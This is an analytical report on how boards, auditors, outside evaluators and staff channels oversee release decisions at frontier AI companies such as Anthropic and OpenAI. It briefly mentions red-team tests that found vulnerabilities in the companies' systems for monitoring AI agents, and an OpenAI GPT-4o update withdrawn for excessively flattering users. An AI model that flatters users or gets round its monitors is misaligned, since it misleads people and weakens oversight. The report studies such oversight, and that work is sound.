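Delaware's courts may provide some of the enforcement that the accord lacks. Since the 1996 case *Caremark*, directors of a Delaware company have had a duty to make a good-faith effort to oversee its risks. They breach it if they set up no system for learning about the main risks, or if they knowingly ignore the system's warnings. In 2019 the state's supreme court applied the duty to the directors of an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The court reasoned that food safety was central to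 the company's business, so the board needed its own way of monitoring it.

In September 2021, the Court of Chancery allowed the main claim in a shareholder lawsuit against Boeing's directors to proceed. The shareholders had sued on the company's behalf after two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. The ruling was based on allegations that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board did not discuss safety regularly, that managers had no set procedure for bringing safety problems to it, and that the directors treated the first crash largely as a public relations matter. The judge decided only that the case could continue, and the directors settled before trial for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

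Boeing's directors received plenty of information about production and profits, and could have assumed that engineers and regulators were handling safety. Directors of an AI company could likewise assume that the safety team is handling it. They would struggle to argue that catastrophic misuse is a side issue, especially at Anthropic, which warns in its share filing that the damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure. That argument is even harder for the boards of companies that signed the accord, because their executives have promised to bring the subject to a board committee.

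To show that directors breached their duty of oversight, a claimant has to prove bad faith, which is very difficult. Carelessness isn't enough. Directors who read a risk assessment, ask sensible questions and approve a dangerous model have probably done their duty. Any damages normally go to the company, not to the victims. This is a Delaware rule, and courts in Washington, where Microsoft is incorporated, and Texas, where SpaceX is, need not follow it.

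A board can easily meet the Boeing standard. It needs a committee responsible for catastrophic misuse, a written rule on what managers must report and how soon, a regular place for the subject on the agenda, and minutes that record what directors asked. Those minutes would be the best evidence of whether the oversight was genuine.

### The five days in November 2023

A board's legal power to dismiss a chief executive is of little use if directors cannot exercise it without losing their seats. On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying, without giving examples, that he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, learned of the decision shortly before the public did, and within three days it had offered jobs to Altman and to staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about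 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned, including Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. By 22 November Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

Sceptics of board oversight conclude from Sam Altman's return to OpenAI that a board cannot effectively use its authority over a popular chief executive. The directors had the legal right to fire him, but their decision did not last because the staff and the largest investor wanted him back. Many employees also had money at stake, since OpenAI was arranging a sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

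The episode is an imperfect test of a safety veto because the directors were not trying to stop a particular model. A law firm that later reviewed the events for OpenAI's new board found that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety. The directors also handled the dismissal badly. They had no permanent successor ready, and they expected hundreds of people to accept a sudden decision with only one vague sentence of explanation.

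The board's earlier trouble with Altman is more instructive. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss him, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist*, describes a board meeting in late 2022 at which he said that a joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4. A year before the dismissal, and without harming anyone, Toner found that the safety board had approved only one of them, simply by asking for the documents.

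Defenders of the present structures reply that directors now have options short of dismissing the chief executive. The SSC can hold back one model for a few weeks. Employees then have much less reason to revolt, because they keep their leader and Microsoft has nobody to hire. In 2026 OpenAI's executives cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's postponed a training run, and neither company collapsed, though executives can persuade staff to accept their own decisions more easily than directors can impose one. OpenAI's directors can now also point to a signed agreement that forbids them to consider shareholders' profits on safety questions, and to two attorneys general who expect them to keep it. Anthropic's trustees own no shares and don't need shareholders' votes to stay in office.

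These changes probably make a delay enforceable if the chief executive accepts it. If the chief executive threatens to resign, the directors are in nearly the same position as in 2023. No agreement with a state can make researchers stay, and far more money is now at stake. Media reports put Anthropic's possible value at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, so even a 5% fall after a public quarrel would cost its shareholders at least $75 billion. Directors who might have to dismiss a chief executive over safety should have a successor in mind, their evidence in writing and an explanation ready to publish the same day.

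### Signs of weak oversight

The plainest warning sign is that directors hear of a launch after it has happened, as in Toner's account of ChatGPT. Directors can also be brought in too late under an orderly procedure. Anthropic's directors ordinarily receive a Risk Report once it has been approved, when a reversal would embarrass everyone involved. Infrequent meetings can cause the same problem. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and GPT-6.2 in November, so a committee that met only in September and December would have missed the second launch. The committee should receive the file when the chief executive does and have a fixed number of days to object to any model that has crossed a new threshold.

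A committee without its own staff is weak. Four part-time directors can't properly read several hundred pages of test results, and they will tend to rely on whoever wrote the summary. OpenAI's undertakings to Delaware usefully entitle the nonprofit to operational support and contact with the company's employees, but those employees work for the people the committee is checking. Two or three analysts whom only the committee can hire and dismiss would cost very little compared with training a model.

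The sign of weak oversight that is hardest to see from outside is that the directors get all their information from management. They may receive long reports and hear from the safety officer every quarter, but always with the chief executive in the room. A better committee meets privately with the safety officer and with the auditors, receives the advisory group's dissents in full, and occasionally asks for a document nobody has offered, as Toner did.

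## Auditing the review and hearing from staff who object

Auditors and the company's own staff can give directors information that executives have not filtered. An auditor might check whether the company followed its procedure, whether its controls work, or whether its leaders' judgement was sound. A good result on one of these checks is little evidence of a good result on the others.

Suppose a company releases a model on 4 May. Both signatories approved it on 2 May, after reading the advisory group's recommendation, so the company followed its procedure. But an engineer had turned off the main filter for one group of customers, so a control had failed. The signatories had also shown poor judgement by accepting an estimate of the filter's strength from testers who knew no biology. A lawyer could check the signatures from dated documents, but the audit would also need an engineer with access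 to the live system to find the disabled filter and a biologist to criticise the estimate.

Procedure is the easiest of the three to check, but an auditor who looks at only a sample can miss problems. If one release in 20 lacked a valid sign-off, an auditor who checked 20 at random from a long list would find nothing wrong 36% of the time. Models near a capability threshold have few enough releases that an auditor can check them all.

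### An internal audit team

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a team could work. Its head, the chief audit executive, identifies the company's largest risks and proposes an audit plan for the coming months. The board approves the plan and receives the findings directly. The auditors can work at three levels, which differ a good deal in cost.

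| Level | What auditors examine | Skills needed | How fast findings go out of date | Friction with releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Tests for dangerous abilities, filters, refusals | Scarce AI safety specialists | Fast, because jailbreaks and models change | High |
| System | Access controls, logs, monitoring, protection of weights, response to incidents | Mostly ordinary IT and security auditing | More slowly | Medium |
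| Governance | Release approvals, safety committees, escalation, overrides | Established audit methods | Slowest | Low |

A new team should probably start with systems and governance. Outside specialists already test models, but Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone checks companies' governance or their compliance with their own safety frameworks. Auditors can do this work without expertise in virology. In the summer of 2026, an auditor could have compared a list of OpenAI's hacking tests with a list of the systems it was monitoring and noticed that the main monitor did not cover ExploitGym.

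The paper favours a mixed team, in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in outside specialists for the technical work. These specialists help with the shortage of skills, but an attacker could target anyone who can read code and logs. The company can reduce this danger by giving auditors different levels of access, having them work in a closed room, or limiting how long they have access and how much they can retrieve.

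Deciding how often to audit is harder. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit would cover three or four releases, most of which would have been on sale for months. Quarterly or continuous audits would be more current but would take more of the safety team's time. Internal auditors are also employees, and in a company run by its founders they may hesitate to criticise a founder's decision. The board, not the chief executive, should therefore set the chief audit executive's pay and decide whether to dismiss them.

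### Anthropic's yearly check on procedure

About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to assess whether it kept the main procedural commitments in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The policy excludes "substantive outcomes" from this review, so a Risk Report with a badly mistaken estimate would pass if the right people had received it.

The review is still worth having, because several of the commitments are easy to check but could easily be broken without anyone noticing. A reviewer can count the employees who received the full Risk Report, or ask for the minutes of each quarterly update to the board. The vaguer commitments are much harder to audit. For example, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) must approve "relevant" deployment decisions, but a reviewer who found an unapproved decision could not easily show that it counted as relevant.

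The policy does not specify who chooses this reviewer or require Anthropic to publish the findings. Publishing them would do the company little harm, since a list of missed deadlines would not help an attacker.

### Outside review of Risk Reports

Anthropic has separate rules for outside reviewers who assess its judgement. They receive the Risk Report with only the redactions that the law or Anthropic's legal rights require. They consider whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is strong, whether they disagree with its main claims, and how Anthropic could reduce the risk further. They also assess whether the redactions in the public version are justified.

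Anthropic picks the reviewers after consulting its board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. Reviewers need experience in testing for dangerous abilities and a reason to be candid, such as a reputation to protect. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and those people may not have close personal relationships with anyone there. Anthropic sends the reviewers the report within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, and asks them for public comments within 30 days.

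The review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and the public version also leaves out information that readers need to judge the conclusions. Danger from misuse is not enough on its own to make a review compulsory.

The trustees can demand a review in such a case, but they had not yet done so, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, The Next Web's article about the August 2026 report.

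Anthropic may already have met the first condition. In November, METR concluded that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that, on her reading, Anthropic had crossed the threshold. However, Anthropic itself decides whether it has. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis within weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish also accepted that Anthropic's heavy redactions made METR's work harder for others to check.

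### What the reviewers found

In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic argued, based partly on a survey of its staff, that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, because the survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

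Anthropic had therefore reached what was probably the right answer from weak evidence. A check on procedure would have missed the problem entirely.

Two METR reviews of the August report show how much the terms of a review can vary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026), the reviewers also saw extensive internal data. They agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. They might not have been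 able to dispute the report on that threshold if they had seen only the report.

According to its table of contents, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the misalignment assessment. A model can quickly check a long document for inconsistencies, but its review of its own safety is hardly independent.

None of these reviews deals with misuse by people. SecureBio has published a pilot review of the previous Risk Report and in October was reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons.

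### Who audits, and with what access

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact some details, but the evaluators can object publicly to the redactions. The top tier adds access close to an employee's.

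Only METR is in the top tier. Six of its staff have desks at Anthropic, company laptops and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. SecureBio, which reviews the chapter that matters most for catastrophic misuse, is in the lowest tier, so it needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after this review.

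Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and in October was in talks with Hugging Face. METR is one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors. Google and Meta have less extensive arrangements, but they, Anthropic and OpenAI all gave METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

Some of the best work on whether controls work has come from short tests in which someone attacks them. METR lists two, each lasting three weeks. In March 2026 it published the results of a test in which one of its staff attacked some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents. In October it published a similar test at OpenAI with Redwood Research, another nonprofit. In both, testers found new vulnerabilities that an auditor who only read a description of the monitoring would probably have missed.

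How freely evaluators may publish is still disputed. In September, Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence". Yet Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, citing unnamed sources, reported that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and that it reserved the right to approve publication only with firms it had not worked with before. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve whole reports.

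Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank cannot choose its examiner. METR depends on Anthropic for access, even if not for money, and other developers might be less welcoming to an evaluator that had embarrassed one of them. The six signatories of the White House accord may also choose their own auditors.

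### Channels for staff

An employee who works with a filter every day may notice months before an auditor arrives that somebody has turned it off. To use this knowledge, a company needs a reporting channel that does not run through the person whose decision the employee is questioning.

At Anthropic, staff can report possible violations of the safety policy anonymously or under their own names. Besides the RSO, at least one executive who does not report to the RSO must be able to receive these reports. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, document its findings and protect the person from retaliation. The board receives a quarterly update that includes reports the company could not substantiate. This is a good rule, because otherwise managers could keep a complaint from the board by deciding that it was unfounded. Anthropic must promptly notify the board of any substantiated report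 that involves a material safety risk, and it may also tell the public.

The channel covers breaches of the policy, but an employee may object that the policy allowed a bad decision. Now that Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause, releasing a model with weak safeguards may not breach the policy. A scientist who thinks the chief executive has misread the evidence also needs somewhere to send that objection. The simplest solution is for the channel to accept reports about any serious risk, whether or not someone has broken a rule.

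Anthropic also limits its use of non-disparagement clauses, which forbid people to criticise a company. It will not use them in a way that discourages current or former employees, or job candidates, from raising safety concerns publicly, and anyone who signs one may reveal that it exists. Refusing such a clause can be expensive. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, said he had given up equity in the company so that he could criticise it.

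California's SB 53 gives legal protection to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague in similar work who has the authority to investigate or correct the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.

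Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, update the person who made a report every month on the investigation, and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those accused in them. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

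The Act leaves out many people who might notice a danger, such as a salesperson who learns that a customer has shared an account. It also does not list journalists or outside safety organisations among those an employee may report to.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which Balesni had also worked on. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases. All three had wanted developers to preserve the written reasoning that lets people monitor what a model is doing.

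The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* describes what led to the dismissals. On 1 September a news site published details of the design of OpenAI's Astra model, and OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal. Greenblatt was then a researcher at Redwood, and METR had hired him to help with its investigation. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

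On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and Mission Advisory Council. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to preserve its ability to monitor models, and to continue supporting open discussion between its researchers and outside experts. They also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with safety organisations. OpenAI replied the next day in a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes at length.

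| Point in dispute | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | They broke clear policies on sensitive information, and the breach of trust went beyond what their letter describes | Korbak believes it was his warnings about monitoring |
| Contact with outsiders | It had not approved the use of Signal, though this was not the only reason | Talking to METR was Korbak's job; Balesni had permission to speak to Greenblatt and removed secrets first |
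| Confidential information | They mishandled it | They never shared it with anyone outside the company |
| Wang's access to an executive's email | The access itself was not the problem | She had asked IT to remove it, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported this within minutes |

OpenAI has not publicly identified the information, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. In a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that he was given his reason orally, without details. OpenAI had a real interest in protecting the design of its models, and even Anthropic withholds the design of its own models from METR. An employer may also have legal reasons not to publish evidence against former staff. But a company that wanted to punish dissent could give the same explanation.

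SB 53 would probably not protect a conversation with METR or Redwood, because neither is on the Act's list of recipients for protected disclosures. It might protect the researchers' warnings inside OpenAI if those warnings concerned a specific and substantial danger, as the Act requires. OpenAI would then have to produce its evidence in court.

The dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking up, whichever account is true. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns, although he is not a neutral witness. thezvi argues in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI cannot repair this by saying it supports open discussion, because it would say so whether or not it meant it. Clear written rules on outside contacts would be more convincing. OpenAI could also let the SSC hire an independent lawyer to examine the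 evidence in confidence and publish a one-sentence conclusion.

OpenAI still went ahead with embedded assessors in November, so the researchers' fear that the dismissals would end its work with METR did not come true. Twenty Democratic members of Congress wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October to ask what the three had shared and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They requested answers by 13 November.

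### Signs that a channel has failed

A year without any reports should usually not reassure directors, because staff may be afraid to report problems. Suppose that 200 employees know enough to spot a problem, and each has a 2% chance of seeing one in any quarter. If half of those who see a problem report it, the company should expect eight reports a year, and the chance of receiving none is less than one in a thousand. If fear reduces the share who report to one in 20, the chance of receiving none rises to about 45%. Directors can test for this by asking staff in an anonymous survey whether they have seen a serious problem and kept quiet about it.

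Another bad sign is an objection that reaches directors through the press. According to the members' letter, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The letter attributes this account to The New York Times and adds that OpenAI left the warnings out of an earlier reply to Congress (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). If the account is accurate, the employees reached executives, but nobody with the power to overrule those executives acted on the warning. A rule that sends every written safety objection to the SSC, along with management's answer, would have given the directors a chance to act.

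Staff can send the same message by resigning. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in the same week as the dismissals and published an essay arguing that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi identifies him as the lead writer of the Astra system card. When someone who has seen that much of the evidence leaves, a director should interview them without management present.

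A channel can also fail because nobody can use it safely. After OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, the law firm that investigated reportedly gave employees no confidential way to share what they knew. Staff with information about him would have had to give it under their own names, after he had returned to his job.

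## Evidence on whether leadership review works

Leadership review works if it stops or restricts unsafe releases, makes the company fix weak safeguards before launch, and seldom delays a safe model. A company can have two signatories, a board committee, outside auditors and an anonymous reporting channel, and still release a dangerous model.

Even insiders would struggle to count the cases where leadership review worked. Leaders who stop a model never find out what people would have done with it. When they approve one and no catastrophe follows, the model may have been safe, or nobody may have seriously tried to misuse it. A review that never refuses a model could be worthless, or staff could take it so seriously that they fix every problem before submitting a model.

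The most useful record would compare the release plan that staff first proposed with the one that leaders signed, showing whether leaders had shortened the customer list or sent a filter back for repair. Companies rarely publish the first plan, so outsiders mostly see the dramatic decisions, such as Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra. These decisions show that leaders sometimes hold a model back, but outsiders can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many other models leaders should have held back.

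### Why a clean record proves little

Suppose that developers have released 40 highly capable models and none has led to a catastrophe. If every release carries the same independent chance *p* of causing one, the chance of seeing none in 40 is (1 − *p*)^40, which falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 7.2%. At 95% confidence, then, this record rules out only risks above about 7.2% per release, and a risk anywhere near that would be appalling. Developers would need about 300 releases without a catastrophe to bring the limit below 1%, and about 3,000 to bring it below 0.1%.

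The clean record is even weaker evidence that the review itself works. Suppose that 1% of releases would end in catastrophe without a review, and that a working review halves that rate. The chance of 40 releases without a catastrophe is then 67% with no review and 82% with a working one. Someone who had given the review a 50% chance of working should raise that estimate only to about 55%.

Real releases provide weaker evidence than this. Early models could not have helped a terrorist much, so only models near a capability threshold test the reviewers. If five of the 40 were that capable, the limit for those five rises to 45%. An attack may also take years to prepare, so the absence of one so far is little evidence about a model released last month.

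Serious flaws found after release would be more informative than catastrophes because they are more common. If a later check found that 8 of the 40 models had been released with a flaw that should have blocked them, the estimated rate would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of 9% to 36%. That range is still wide, but a board could act on it. Somebody would have to look for the flaws and use the same definition of "serious" each time.

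### Scores for written promises

Because there are so few outcomes to count, researchers have mostly graded companies' promises. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of twelve companies' frameworks, but such a count gives a vague sentence the same weight as a detailed rule. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the same twelve companies on how much they had committed to do.

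The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored companies on 65 criteria based on the risk management framework by Campos and colleagues. Scores on each criterion could range from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for an exemplary rule. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, a second scored governance, and two others checked all the results. Identification, analysis, treatment and governance each made up a quarter of the total score.

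Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest at 8%. A company that adopted the best rule among its competitors on every criterion would score 54% overall and 75% on governance, where the median was only 20%. Most companies could therefore improve their governance a great deal by adopting rules that other companies already have.

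The table gives the governance scores most relevant to leadership review. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, does well on several of them.

| What the framework should provide | OpenAI | Anthropic | Other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for deciding whether to proceed | 75% | 75% | Eight at 50% or above; xAI and Cohere 10% |
| An executive risk officer | 0% | 75% | Cohere, G42 and Microsoft 25%; the rest 0% |
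| A committee that advises on risk | 90% | 10% | Meta and Naver 25% |
| Someone who challenges management | 50% | 25% | G42 and NVIDIA 50%; Meta 25%; the rest 10% or below |
| Risk oversight by the board | 90% | 25% | Naver 90%; the rest 10% or below |
| An oversight body besides the board | 0% | 75% | Google DeepMind 10%; the rest 0% |
| Internal audit | 0% | 25% | Microsoft 50%; G42 25%; the rest 10% or below |
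| External audit | 50% | 75% | G42 90% |

Most companies have written down how they will decide on a release, but far fewer have named anyone to object to the decision or check it afterwards. Nine of the twelve companies scored 10% or below on board oversight, which leaves the chief executive with wide discretion.

OpenAI scored 90% on board oversight for a passage that lets its Safety and Security Committee demand reports and review decisions, and lets the board reverse them. The score doesn't depend on whether the committee has used these powers, and its chair has declined to say whether it has. Naver also scored 90% on board oversight, for leaving the final decision to its board or the board's risk committee, but it scored only 10% overall. Giving a board the final decision may not help much if the company has few rules on what evidence the board receives.

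Stelling and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They graded whether a framework describes a process, not how good the process is, so a company could score highly for a threshold it had set far too high. Companies may also do more or less in private than they promise in public. The scoring involves judgement, and some of the researchers helped write the framework on which they based the criteria. They also disclose that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. They published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check them for bias.

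A low score may also partly reflect legal advice to keep commitments vague, since California can fine a company for breaking its own framework.

### What has changed since the scoring

The study graded Anthropic's policy of May 2025. The researchers finished their assessment before Anthropic published version 3.0 in February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause. They noted that Anthropic explained that change at length, which at least lets outsiders dispute its reasons, while xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened some of their commitments without a clear justification.

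Anthropic's 25% score for board oversight would probably be higher now, because its directors must approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk. It lost marks for having no designated risk committee. It has since disclosed a board safety and risk committee in a share filing, but that wouldn't raise its score because the researchers count only what is in the safety framework. The board committees that six companies promised in the White House accord wouldn't count either, for the same reason.

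OpenAI's April 2025 framework still seems to be in force, so its scores should still apply until the promised replacement appears. All twelve companies scored 0% on whether they promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Anthropic has since agreed to let some evaluators publish without its approval, though it can redact details.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than frameworks. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six subjects, using public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. The July edition gave no company more than a C+. The last column below comes from the previous edition, *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

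| Company | Overall, July 2026 | Safety framework, July 2026 | Governance, July 2026 | Governance, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C- | C- |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | D+ |
| xAI | F | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D |
| Mistral | F | F | F | Not graded |

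The governance grade is a poor measure of release decisions. Three of its four indicators concern whistleblowing: whether the company publishes its policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. The fourth is the company's legal structure. The panel also gained a member between the two editions, and the experts chose their own weights for the indicators, so a one-step change in the grade may mean very little.

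The experts' comments are more helpful than the letters. They want OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). They find it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives, and they note that Meta's board has no stated power over deployment. The experts used newer documents than Stelling and colleagues did and found much the same weaknesses.

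OpenAI also disclosed in the survey that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", so employees had wide access to a model that outsiders had not finished testing. No other company in the Index disclosed how its outside testing related to internal use, so OpenAI's answer may make it look worse than the others.

The experts received their evidence on 3 June 2026, so OpenAI's grade does not reflect the Hugging Face break-in, the Astra release or the dismissal of three safety researchers. The Index also includes an indicator for whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A company can reject that position and still have an excellent release review, so part of the overall grade measures a company's opinions.

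Company rankings depend on the method used. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one percentage point ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework described its threat scenarios more explicitly, while the Index puts Google DeepMind well ahead. Both groups of researchers could be right about what they measured, but neither observed a company deciding on a release.

No one has shown that companies with higher-scoring frameworks make safer decisions. Even if a researcher had a reliable count of bad releases for all twelve companies, the correlation between scores and bad releases would have to be stronger than about 0.58 to be distinguishable from chance at the usual 95% level. A study of that size would probably miss a moderate reduction in risk from good frameworks.

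### Admissions and missing documents

The record of what companies have done is less complete than the scores but often more informative. Companies' own admissions are the easiest part to believe. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that it had not fully met some of its policy's procedural requirements in the first year, for instance by finishing a set of tests late, but it considered the effect on safety minimal. The admission is mildly reassuring because someone had evidently checked the company's conduct against its rules.

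OpenAI made a more worrying admission in May 2025, after withdrawing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. Some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because test scores were good and early users liked the model. It later called this the wrong decision. Flattery isn't catastrophic misuse, but leaders could make the same mistake by trusting good filter scores over a virologist's unease about a model.

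It is also easy to verify that a document is missing. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card (a public summary of a model's tests and limits), although it had promised in its framework to share its evaluation results. The following month, xAI published a final framework that omitted the draft's capability thresholds. Grok 4 had exceeded the thresholds for cyber abilities. xAI also dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, and changed "would" to "may" in several places. This is the most worrying pattern, because xAI loosened its rules just after a model had failed to meet them.

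Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card some weeks later. Google called the first version experimental, which shows how a company can let the public use a model before the paperwork for a full release is due.

Some promises lapsed without being tied to a particular launch. OpenAI's 2023 framework said that qualified outsiders would audit its evaluation results. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI ignored both that commitment and another to test versions of its models specially trained for particular kinds of misuse. The 2025 framework lets OpenAI decide whether a release needs outside testing. The commentary calls the new wording weaker but more honest. It also predicted that none of the Safety Advisory Group, the Safety and Security Committee or the board would successfully oppose a decision by OpenAI's leaders. The withholding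 of GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't refute this prediction, because OpenAI has not disclosed any disagreement between its leaders and those bodies.

### The early safety board at OpenAI

The most serious accounts concern the safety board that OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft at the time of GPT-4. In one, former director Helen Toner discovered that chief executive Sam Altman had misreported the safety board's decision on three GPT-4 features. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* adds that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, and that Altman did not tell the directors. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes the India deployment as one of the warning signs that led the directors to dismiss Altman in November 2023.

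In May 2026 a court heard Musk's claim that OpenAI had illegally betrayed its nonprofit origins by becoming a for-profit company. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified under oath by video that Altman had once told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no". *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) relays the exchange from The Verge's report.

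Tasha McCauley, another of the directors who dismissed Altman, also testified. She had worried that Altman was not open enough with the directors for OpenAI's unusual structure to work. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that she described growing doubts that the nonprofit's board meaningfully oversaw the business, at a time when she expected the stakes for AI safety to rise.

Of these accounts, Murati's is the best evidence that someone misrepresented the review, because she described her own conversation and risked prosecution for perjury if she lied. But she now runs a competing AI company, and she was recalling a single conversation. McCauley's testimony is consistent with the account of the GPT-4 features, but it is a general complaint about openness and doesn't confirm what the safety board had approved. Toner checked the documents on those features, but the documents aren't public.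 Outsiders have to rely on secondary accounts of what the directors learned about the India test.

KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury sided with Altman and that Musk planned to appeal. The verdict doesn't show what the jurors thought of Murati's evidence, because they had to decide Musk's claims about OpenAI's nonprofit mission and could have rejected those even if they believed her.

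If the accounts are accurate, neither failure came from the safety board's judgement, so better scientists on it would not have prevented them. In India, the model went into use before the safety board had approved it. With the GPT-4 features, the directors heard a different decision from the one the safety board had reached. A written decision sent straight from the safety board to the directors would have exposed the false report about the features, and a technical lock on unapproved models might have stopped the test in India.

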